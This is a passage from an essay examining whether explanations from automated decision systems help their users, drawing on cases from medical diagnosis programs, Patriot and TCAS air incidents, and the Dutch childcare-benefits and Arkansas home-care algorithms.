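Each part was a sum of points. A finding that occurs in only one disease added 80 points to that disease's score, while a finding that usually has some other cause added only 4. The program accepted the leading diagnosis if it had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. Otherwise it asked more questions.

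Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. It got 25 right, counting tentative answers. The hospital's own doctors got 28 right, and the experts who discussed the cases in print got 35. The researchers concluded that the system was not reliable enough for clinical use.

INTERNIST-I's most common fault in the test was attributing findings to the wrong cause. In one case the patient had low potassium, which can help cause hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. The program treated the low potassium as a result of the encephalopathy and so never looked for a separate cause. A doctor who could see that step might well have objected to it. This somewhat supports giving doctors the reasons, although the test used old cases and no doctor was relying on the program.

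In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1987), Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits asked why so few programs were advising doctors. They wrote that programs like INTERNIST-I, which matched patients against profiles of diseases, could not explain how they reached their conclusions. This isn't quite fair to INTERNIST-I, which listed the findings its leading diagnosis accounted for and those it was disregarding, but did not show the reasoning that connected the findings to the diagnosis.

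Explanation came last on their list of weaknesses. The programs also had trouble with unusual forms of a disease, changes over time, diseases that affected each other, and the effects of earlier treatment. A program with all these problems would give poor advice even if its explanations were perfect. Schwartz and colleagues criticized programs like MYCIN for other reasons, mainly that the rules interacted unpredictably and could not cover a field as broad as internal medicine.

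They did think it "obviously unreasonable" for a doctor to rely on a program without explanations, because the doctor is responsible for the patient. That argument is about what doctors ought to do, and doesn't show that missing explanations had discouraged doctors from using these programs. They also wrote that a program must justify its conclusions to the doctor, citing Teach and Shortliffe's survey.

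INTERNIST-I developers Miller and Masarie later offered a different explanation in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). They argued that so few doctors had accepted diagnostic programs partly because early developers had been too ambitious about what the programs should do. In their view, a doctor consulting an "oracle" answers its questions and otherwise defers to it, which wastes her skill at observing patients and gives her too little control over how to use the program's knowledge. Shortliffe summarised this criticism and agreed with it in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*.

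An oracle might also hide its reasons, but it doesn't have to. MYCIN displayed the reasons for its advice and was still an oracle in this sense, because it controlled the conversation. A doctor who knew an important fact could not enter it until the program prompted for it.

Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference*, gives more practical reasons for abandoning the design. A consultation with INTERNIST-I took 60 to 90 minutes and required an account on a research computer at Stanford. The team had also realised that most doctors faced with a hard case needed help with only part of the diagnosis.

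The replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer and answered within seconds to a few minutes. A doctor could look up the findings of a disease, or enter a few findings and get a list of diseases that might explain them. She could also enter her own diagnosis, and QMR would list reasons for and against it: the findings it explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and further findings worth checking.

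QMR became a commercial product in the 1990s, but sales eventually faltered and it is no longer available. Miller suspects that the company did not train doctors well enough. At demonstrations, even very capable doctors could not use QMR productively after an hour's lecture. They needed to work with an experienced user on problems that mattered to them.

INTERNIST-I only partly fits MITRE's rationale. Its users could not see all of its reasoning, and seeing more might have exposed some of its mistakes. But better explanations would not have shortened the consultations, given more doctors access to the computer, or made the program accurate enough.

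### Why MYCIN never reached the clinic

MYCIN's builders had several reasons for not introducing it into patient care. The program needed to know more about other infections, but two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford and money was hard to find. The researchers had also become more interested in designing better programs. They say they could have tested MYCIN in a clinic anyway, with fairly little extra work, but they didn't because they expected doctors to reject it "for mundane reasons".

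One reason was that doctors did not feel they needed the system. The researchers had evidence that many were prescribing antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices.

The system would also have been very inconvenient to use. A doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, there were pauses between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour.

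This is good evidence that explanations were not enough to make a system usable. It is weaker evidence about whether doctors need explanations, because the builders were predicting how doctors would react. No group of doctors tried MYCIN on their own patients and then stopped using it. Doctors would presumably have found a version without explanations even less attractive, but nobody tested that either.

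The group's next program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy for patients in research trials, and the Stanford oncology clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. It also explained its advice, showing a brief justification at the top of the screen when a doctor moved the cursor to a recommended dose. But the researchers had started by studying how information moved around the clinic, and they designed almost everything else differently from MYCIN.

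Doctors using ONCOCIN filled in an on-screen form that looked like the paper one it replaced. This took five to seven minutes, and they could enter the information in any order. At first they had to justify even small changes to a recommended dose. They objected, so the researchers dropped this requirement for changes that made no medical difference. The researchers later added a printer that produced the visit notes doctors would otherwise have had to dictate, which immediately made the system more attractive.

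Since both programs explained their advice, explanations can't account for the difference between them. Convenience is the more likely cause, but ONCOCIN had other advantages. The clinic's own oncologists helped to design it, and a staff member was there to help whenever it was running. The builders still believed in explanation and kept working on it after the survey, but they concluded that a program also had to meet a need doctors recognised without taking up more of their time.

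Szolovits and Pauker reached a similar conclusion in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, written about fifteen years after their 1978 review of the field. They thought that perhaps the greatest obstacle was a lack of patient data that programs could read, together with the difficulty of fitting advice into a doctor's day. Without such data, doctors had to retype everything for each program, often in a different vocabulary. Szolovits had co-written the 1987 article that called it unreasonable to rely on programs without explanations.

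Not all medical advice systems failed, and the ones people remember as failures were mostly the ambitious ones. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, acknowledged that no single diagnostic program was in widespread use, but he called this picture misleading because many simpler systems had become common.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center helped train, recommended treatments for cancer patients. The Daily Dot reported in 2018 that 230 hospitals worldwide were using it for 13 types of cancer. A lack of explanations had not stopped these hospitals from adopting it, though their doctors may still have ignored its recommendations.

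In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents from the previous year. The documents described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's specialists and customers had found. Cancer Health's *IBM's Supercomputer Allegedly Made Often Inaccurate Cancer Treatment Recommendations* gives one example. For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson suggested a drug that can cause severe or fatal bleeding.

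The documents largely attributed Watson's erroneous and unsafe advice to its training, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. IBM's engineers and the Sloan Kettering doctors had trained it on a small number of "synthetic" cases, which Morris (2018) describes as hypothetical cases used in place of real patient data.

IBM disputed the report, and Morris notes that no patients were harmed. Advisory Board (2018) adds that IBM said it had released 11 updates in the past year, and that Sloan Kettering believed the examples came from tests of the system. The bleeding case may therefore be an error caught in testing, and it isn't evidence that a doctor nearly gave someone the wrong drug.

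Missing explanations are not among the causes given above, but other people have blamed them. In *People Don't Trust AI* (2018), an essay for The Conversation, the Oxford researcher Vyacheslav Polonski argued that Watson put doctors off whether or not they agreed with it. If it recommended what they already had in mind, they saw little point in it. If it recommended something else, they decided it was incompetent, and it could not explain its recommendation well enough to change their minds. His account is probably the closest anyone has come to describing a real system that fits MITRE's rationale.

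Polonski's argument plausibly explains why doctors would distrust Watson, but it doesn't show that they should have trusted it more. If some of Watson's advice was unsafe, doctors who thought it incompetent were sometimes right, and a more persuasive Watson might have changed their minds for the worse.

An explanation would not have helped much in the bleeding case either. A cancer specialist who knows that a drug can cause fatal bleeding doesn't need Watson's reasons to see that it is wrong for a patient who is already bleeding badly. In less obvious cases, a doctor would have gained more from knowing how Watson had learned to make recommendations than from an explanation of each one. If she had known that the advice for a certain kind of patient rested on a few invented cases, she could have been more careful with all such advice. In MITRE's terms, knowing this would have made the system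 more comprehensible, even if it never explained its individual recommendations.

The same information would have helped doctors interpret Watson's good results. The Daily Dot mentions a study in which Watson agreed with one hospital's panel of cancer specialists on more than 90% of breast cancer treatment decisions. That result is little evidence of how Watson would perform on other cancers or at other hospitals. Doctors also can't tell from it which of the remaining recommendations were mistakes and which improved on the panel's choice.

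Bad advice is the better-documented problem with Watson for Oncology. Missing explanations may well have made doctors more suspicious, but it made no sense to persuade them to follow the advice until IBM had corrected it.

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it is easy to miss early on, when treatment is most effective. Sepsis Watch uses a deep learning model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical records, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient's risk is high.

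*The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital came to use the model anyway. The developers worked with the hospital's doctors and nurses to define the problem, tested the model on Duke's own patients before the launch, and kept asking for feedback afterward. They left every decision about diagnosis and treatment to the doctors. Staff could consult a one-page "Model Facts" sheet on what the model was for, how well it had performed and when not to use it.

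The hospital also put specially trained nurses between the model and the doctor. They watched the list of patients at risk and telephoned the emergency doctor about those who worried them. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins show how much the system depended on these nurses. They looked through a patient's chart first, chose a good time to call, and found tactful ways to raise the subject with doctors who outranked them.

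So the doctor did get reasons, but from the nurse. If the nurse mentioned a fever and falling blood pressure, those were good grounds for suspecting sepsis, whether or not they had raised the model's score. In MITRE's terms, the warning was justifiable but not explainable. The same gap caused trouble for the loan officer in the bank example, but it matters less here because the doctor was being asked to take another look at a patient rather than accept a verdict. She could examine him and order tests before deciding on treatment.

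The arrangement is less good at revealing patterns in the model's mistakes. If the model regularly underestimated the risk for some group of patients, the nurses might not call doctors about them, and the doctors would not notice the missing calls. Explaining the warnings would not solve this, because the model would have given none for these patients. The hospital would have to look for missed cases in its records.

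Sepsis Watch shows that doctors will sometimes use a system whose individual predictions can't be explained. Duke did not compare versions with and without explanations, so we don't know whether explanations would have added anything. Nurses and developers also did a great deal of work to make the system acceptable, so a hospital that bought the same model and simply sent its scores to doctors would have a very different system.

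### A recent test in Kenya

More recent systems can produce explanations in fluent English, but fitting them into a clinic still takes work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, which Penda carried out with OpenAI. The tool uses a language model to check a clinician's notes and decisions for possible mistakes during a visit. It interrupts only when it finds one, and the clinician can ignore it.

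The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated a sample of them. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Korom and colleagues say that these results depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' normal work and on an active campaign to get them to use it.

AI Consult is almost the opposite of a Greek oracle, because the clinician decides first and the program then comments on the decision. Its comments include reasons for objecting, such as that an antibiotic won't help against a viral infection. The clinician can check such a reason using what she knows about medicine and the patient, without knowing how the language model produced it. But everyone who had the tool saw its comments, so the study can't separate the value of the reasons from the value of a well-timed reminder.

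## What happens when operators have only seconds to judge a system's advice?

A doctor consulting MYCIN had time to ask for its reasons, but an air-defence crew may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. If they hesitate over a real missile, it may kill them.

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft, whose three crew members died. The news agency AP reported a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The missile damaged the radar, but no Americans were hurt.

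### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into what happened next:

1. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
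2. The crew of a Patriot battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their radar. It meant that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. No answer came, and the system treated silence as a further sign of a hostile missile.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

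John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led a review of the shootdowns, puts the time for this decision at under ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the encounter. Even a minute is very little time to read an explanation, think of an objection and check whether the objection is right.

The crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew did not know that, and waiting would have been a terrible choice if the aircraft had really been a missile.

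The crew could also have asked someone else, but this was not easy because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

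All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1, which could in principle have provided a second check, but nobody had loaded the codes into this battery. Loading them might not have helped. The inquiry suspected that the Tornado's IFF had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, in which case it might not have responded in any mode.

### Would the reasons have saved the Tornado?

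The reasons in a faithful on-screen explanation would have been that the object's path matched that of an anti-radiation missile and that the object had not answered the IFF signal. The crew already knew it had not answered, and the missile symbol implied the rest. Nothing in the explanation would have looked wrong to them.

To see the problem, the crew needed to know that the criteria were very broad. The Patriot's programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on the ones Iraq was known to have, so an aircraft with a broken IFF could meet them just by descending towards its base. The crew could have learned this about the system before the war.

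*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests showed that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training never covered it. Instead, the Patriot community's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question".

The table lists the factors that the British inquiry blamed. The last column is a judgment about whether an on-screen explanation would have helped.

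| Factor | What went wrong | Would seeing the system's reasons have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They were too broad for the known threat from Iraq | Perhaps, if the crew had also known which missiles Iraq had |
| Rules of engagement | They allowed the crew to fire on a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence | No |
| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Only with different training |
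| The Tornado's IFF | It failed without warning the aircrew | Hardly, since the Patriot crew knew there was no answer |
| The battery's IFF | It lacked the Mode 1 codes | Perhaps, if the explanation had listed checks that the system could not make |
| Communications | The battery was cut off from the wider air picture | No, because the system lacked that picture too |
| Routes and instructions for aircrew | Planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions, and guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | No |

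The inquiry did not list missing explanations as a cause. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". Perfect explanations from the Patriot would have left nearly every factor in the table in place.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, came somewhat closer to blaming the information on the screen. It found three main shortfalls in the Patriot incidents: the encrypted form of IFF worked very badly; air-defence systems did not share information; and the Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation were poorly suited to this war. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights.

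With these numbers, even a very accurate classifier would be unreliable. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The problem was worse for anti-radiation missiles. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that Iraq fired none at coalition ground systems during the war, so every warning of an Iraqi one was false.

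The crew could not have known this on the third day of airstrikes. But if they had known that such missiles were unlikely and that the criteria were loose, they would have had reason to doubt the symbol as soon as it appeared. MITRE would classify that knowledge under "comprehensible" rather than "explainable".

### The F/A-18 and the order that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before the Patriot fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. It could select a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

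About a week later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

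A faithful explanation of the track would probably have made things worse, since the radar data did fit the system's criteria for a missile. The officer needed to know what his order would do, so the message "Automatic mode: this will fire" would have been more useful than any explanation of how the system had classified the target.

Having more people look at the same data did not help either. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement may have been reassuring at the time, but it was not independent confirmation if the same interference had misled them all.

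An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

An earlier accident suggests that extra minutes might not have been enough. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's role in military accidents, puts the time between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire at four minutes. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display had no indicator for how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings. An engineer had argued for such an indicator during development.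 It might have prevented the mistake, even though it would not have explained anything about Aegis.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Airline pilots also have only seconds to act on a computer's advice, so they are told to obey it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each one might come dangerously close. It first gives a warning. If the danger continues, it issues a command such as "Climb, climb", usually with 15 to 35 seconds left. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The pilots can see roughly where the other aircraft is, but TCAS does not explain why it chose a climb over a descent.

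On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and some of his equipment was down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

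The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but his crew kept following the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS commands and repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's accident investigators blamed the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS command. They also blamed international and national regulations and manuals, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do if a controller and TCAS disagreed. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after the same sort of conflict.

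Knowing that the Boeing also had a command to descend might have saved the Tupolev, because its crew could have seen at once that the controller's instruction was dangerous. A short explanation can therefore be useful even with half a minute left, provided it contains the decisive fact.

Aviation relied mainly on a clearer rule instead. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also made the software better at reversing its commands when one aircraft is not complying, and European regulators later required the new version.

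### Why obedience suits TCAS better than the Patriot

"Trust the system" was the rule for Patriot crews too, so the difference must lie in what justified the trust.

TCAS depends on obedience, because each command is safe only if the other crew follows the command from its own unit. A pilot who stops to form her own view becomes unpredictable to the other crew, however good her judgment is. The Patriot crew did not have to coordinate with another crew in this way. If they had held their fire, the Tornado would have continued towards its base.

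False alarms also have very different consequences. A pilot who climbs unnecessarily usually loses a little time and fuel, while a Patriot crew that fires unnecessarily may kill people on its own side. Missing a real threat can be fatal in both cases, so it makes sense for pilots to accept many more false alarms than Patriot crews do.

TCAS also has a narrower task, which is to keep apart aircraft whose transponders report their altitude. It uses logic that people wrote rather than a model trained on data. Engineers can run that logic through enormous numbers of simulated encounters and investigate the ones that end badly. This testing did not make TCAS perfect, and its reversals later needed improvement, but it gives pilots a good reason to follow a command they have no time to assess.

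Patriot crews had no comparable assurance. Hawley says the Army assumed operators would compensate for known classification errors but never tested whether they could. Its training also made this unlikely. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes much of the training before the war as rote drill, in which operators learned a set response to each display. Pilots should react to TCAS in roughly this way. But Patriot operators were supposed to catch the system's mistakes, and they can't do that with a drilled response to a symbol that may itself be wrong.

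The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control, but this would help only if they had something to base their decisions on. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced crews would have had enough time or information to overrule the Patriot. Hawley is also pessimistic about asking people to watch a system that is nearly always right and then step in at the critical moment. The general who requested his review described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

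More human control would not always be safer. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, when operators who insisted on judging each one could be overwhelmed. Patriot operators might therefore need to defer to the system during a mass attack but question it when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

### Reasons before and after the decision

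Users who have no time to consider a system's reasons during an emergency need to learn beforehand when the system tends to be wrong. Hawley and colleagues cite earlier research recommending that training cover how reliable the automation is, what makes it fail, and how the situation affects its performance. For a Patriot crew, that would include practising scenarios in which a friendly aircraft's IFF has failed.

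According to Hawley, the Army came to accept that the Patriot is not always right, and trainers began teaching crews to question its classifications. But he wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer than before, and that similar incidents still happened in tests when events departed from the script. Operators need practice judging a system's reasons, or being able to ask for them will not help much.

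Commanders and planners can also use reasons before an operation, when they have far more time. Someone who knew Iraq's arsenal and had read the Patriot's criteria might have asked why they covered missiles that Iraq did not have. The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma rule in much the same way. Tightening the criteria would have protected every friendly aircraft, whereas an on-screen explanation would have left each crew to find the flaw under pressure.

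Explanations can also come after a decision, when operators have time to learn from them. Hawley and colleagues describe an Air Force program called OSCAR that reviewed pilots' performance in an F-16 simulator. It assessed each manoeuvre against the tactics manual and could show the rule behind each criticism. A similar review of a simulated Patriot engagement could show a crew which criteria the target had met and what they might have checked.

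A system that has to act within seconds should record its inputs, its classification, its operating mode and what the crew saw, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident, even if nobody can read the record until the emergency is over. At Überlingen, investigators used flight recorders and radar data to time the conflicting instructions to the second. In the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

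## What happened when officials acted on scores they could not explain?

An official checking a benefit claim has far more time than a Patriot crew. She can ask for documents, call the family and talk to a colleague before she stops a payment. But if the computer flags the claim without giving a reason, she may not know what to look for.

Courts, regulators and parliaments have investigated several systems that produced scores officials acted on but could not explain. Among the best documented are a Dutch model that selected childcare benefit claims for checking, an Arkansas algorithm that set hours of home care, and a statistical rating of teachers in Houston. In each case, much of the harm had causes other than the lack of an explanation.

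### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch state pays part of families' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so a family may have to pay some back. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax administration's benefits office ran a "risk classification model" every month to choose which new or changed claims its staff should check by hand.

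The Dutch data protection authority describes the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report from July 2020. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. The points added up to a risk score, and staff received the claims with the highest scores.

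One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two answers were nine points apart. The office's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. Foreigners living lawfully in the Netherlands can claim the benefit, so citizenship was a poor guide to eligibility. Lawful residence would have been relevant, but the model had no indicator for it. The model treated dual nationals as Dutch, although accounts of the scandal often mention dual nationality.

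The staff who checked the claims could not see which indicators had raised a score. The tax administration confirmed in writing that the employee handling a case "does not know why the system selects" it. This fits MITRE's sample entry unusually well, because the people who lacked the reasons were the system's users. The model's complexity did not excuse this, since the office could have shown them the scorecard.

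Parents knew even less than the officials did. When the model selected a claim, the office could withhold the new payment and usually wrote to the parents to ask for evidence. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer.

The citizenship indicator came to light because someone told the data protection authority in April 2017 that the office was recording applicants' dual nationality. The tax administration replied that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. Two years later the office's director admitted that the administration's replies had been wrong or incomplete, and investigators obtained the scorecards. By then the office had dropped the indicator, but only because it no longer helped to predict errors.

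The authority concluded that using nationality in this way was unnecessary and discriminatory. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of personal data. The cabinet had resigned that January over the wider scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

Some officials might have objected if they had seen "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a flag, but others could already see applicants' nationality and used it themselves. Amnesty International reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, the office investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. In an office like that, showing the reason might have confirmed a prejudice instead of exposing an error, and the scorecard was more useful to an outside regulator.

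### What happened after the model flagged a claim

The worst harm came from what the office did next. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature or a late payment to the nursery was enough for it to reclaim everything a family had received. When parents it had classed as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether this was true. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments. These rules would have been just as harsh if officials had known the reasons for every score.

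The benefits office later tried to separate the model's effects from those of its other checks. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compares 600 childcare claims that the model selected with 600 that the office checked because the family received a large benefit.

| What happened | The model selected the claim | The office checked it because the benefit was large |
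|---|---|---|
| The office wrote to ask for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| The letter clearly stated what it needed | 441 of 448 | 490 of 499 |
| The parent did not reply fully | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| The office then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| The parent objected or asked for a review | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
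| The office accepted the objection or request | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
| The state later recognised the parent as a victim of the scandal | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row is the most striking. Parents whom the model had selected were no more likely than the others to be recognised victims. (It leaves out 100 claims in each group that the researchers had chosen because the parents were victims.)

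This comparison can't show whether a claim was more likely to end in a cut if the model had selected it, because the researchers deliberately picked equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits in both groups. The office also chose not to judge whether the model had selected the right people. Its own staff collected the data, although two outside professors reviewed the method.

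The letters seem to have been clearer than Amnesty International's account suggests. The difference may be partly because Amnesty drew on an ombudsman's investigation of 232 families whom the office had treated especially harshly. A letter can also list the documents to send without explaining why the office doubts the claim.

Even a clear letter did little to protect a parent who did not answer it. In 100 of the sampled cases, the model selected the claim and the office stopped the benefit. The office sent 92 letters in these cases and received only two full replies, but it sent just six reminders. The law required the office to send a reminder and wait until the new deadline had passed before stopping the benefit. In some of its procedures, the office routinely stopped the benefit on the same day it sent the reminder.

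Most victims probably never had a claim flagged by the model. Amnesty International reports that 19,000 parents had received compensation by 2021. The model selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or housing benefit. When the office counted in January 2024, the state had recognised only about 5,500 of them as victims.

A parliamentary inquiry also examined much more than the model. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) quotes its conclusion that those in power were "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights". Among other faults, the inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias.

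The office has promised to use the old model only for research. By December 2024 it was piloting a new one for housing benefit, on the principle that staff must always review selected claims by hand. Staff did this under the old model too, so manual review will be an improvement only if they now know more about why a claim was selected.

### Arkansas's hours of home care

Arkansas used an algorithm to set people's hours of home care, whereas the Dutch model only selected claims to check. The state's ARChoices programme pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to give. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), each with a fixed number of hours.

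Only about 60 of the answers affected the result. On some questions, a score of three instead of four could reduce a person's hours by dozens a month. The nurses did not know how the software worked. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas who represented people who had lost hours, remembers nurses saying, "It's not me; it's the computer."

The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm either and knew of nobody in the department who could, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet from about 2017. The fact sheet gives the plaintiffs' side of the dispute, but on this point it reports what officials admitted under oath.

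A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The state argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that many other people had gained hours. A fairer system might well take hours from some people, so the number of cuts doesn't prove that the algorithm was wrong. But the department had lost the data it used to set the hours for each group, so it could not show that those hours were right.

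Two of the people affected were Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman. Their assessments cut their care to 32 and 35 hours a week. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that Ledgerwood won an appeal within the department in June 2016 because the department's written explanation was inadequate. Jacobs's case went to a federal trial that October.

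At the trial, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the professor who created the RUGs system, to work out which group Jacobs belonged in. Fries and the state's software got different answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state agreed to restore her hours.

The software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had harmed about 19% of recipients, though he considered it a marginal choice between two acceptable versions. The supplier had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours.

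### What an explanation could have caught in Arkansas

Some of these mistakes would have been easy to spot in a list of the facts behind each decision. De Liban found that one assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated. Anyone who saw "no foot problems" among the reasons for that person's hours would have noticed the error. A list of the conditions the software had counted might also have exposed the cerebral palsy mistake, since people with cerebral palsy would have looked for their condition on it.

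The diabetes problem was harder to catch. A person with diabetes could have seen that the condition was missing from the list but assumed that the designers had left it out on purpose. New York uses the version without diabetes. Only someone who knew which version Arkansas had meant to install could recognise the omission as a mistake.

A nurse who did spot a mistake could correct an answer or report a fault, but she could not change the hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal Medicaid official refused to let nurses set the hours in a June 2018 email, after a state court had blocked the algorithm. The official called professional discretion "a subjective methodology".

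Arkansas therefore fits MITRE's rationale poorly, because the rationale assumes a user who can accept or reject a recommendation. Reasons would have been more useful to recipients, who could contest the result, and to the officials who heard their appeals.

The federal judge's ruling in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* led to something close to a test of the effect of better explanations. Jacobs won her claim that the state had not given her adequate notice of the reasons for the cut, but lost her claim that the programme had no ascertainable standards, meaning rules definite enough for people to find out how the state decides. The state rewrote its notices and then resumed cutting hours with the same algorithm.

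The state also started giving people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. This could help someone whose nurse had recorded a sudden recovery by mistake. It was much less useful to someone whose condition and answers had stayed the same, but who had lost hours because the state changed how it used those answers.

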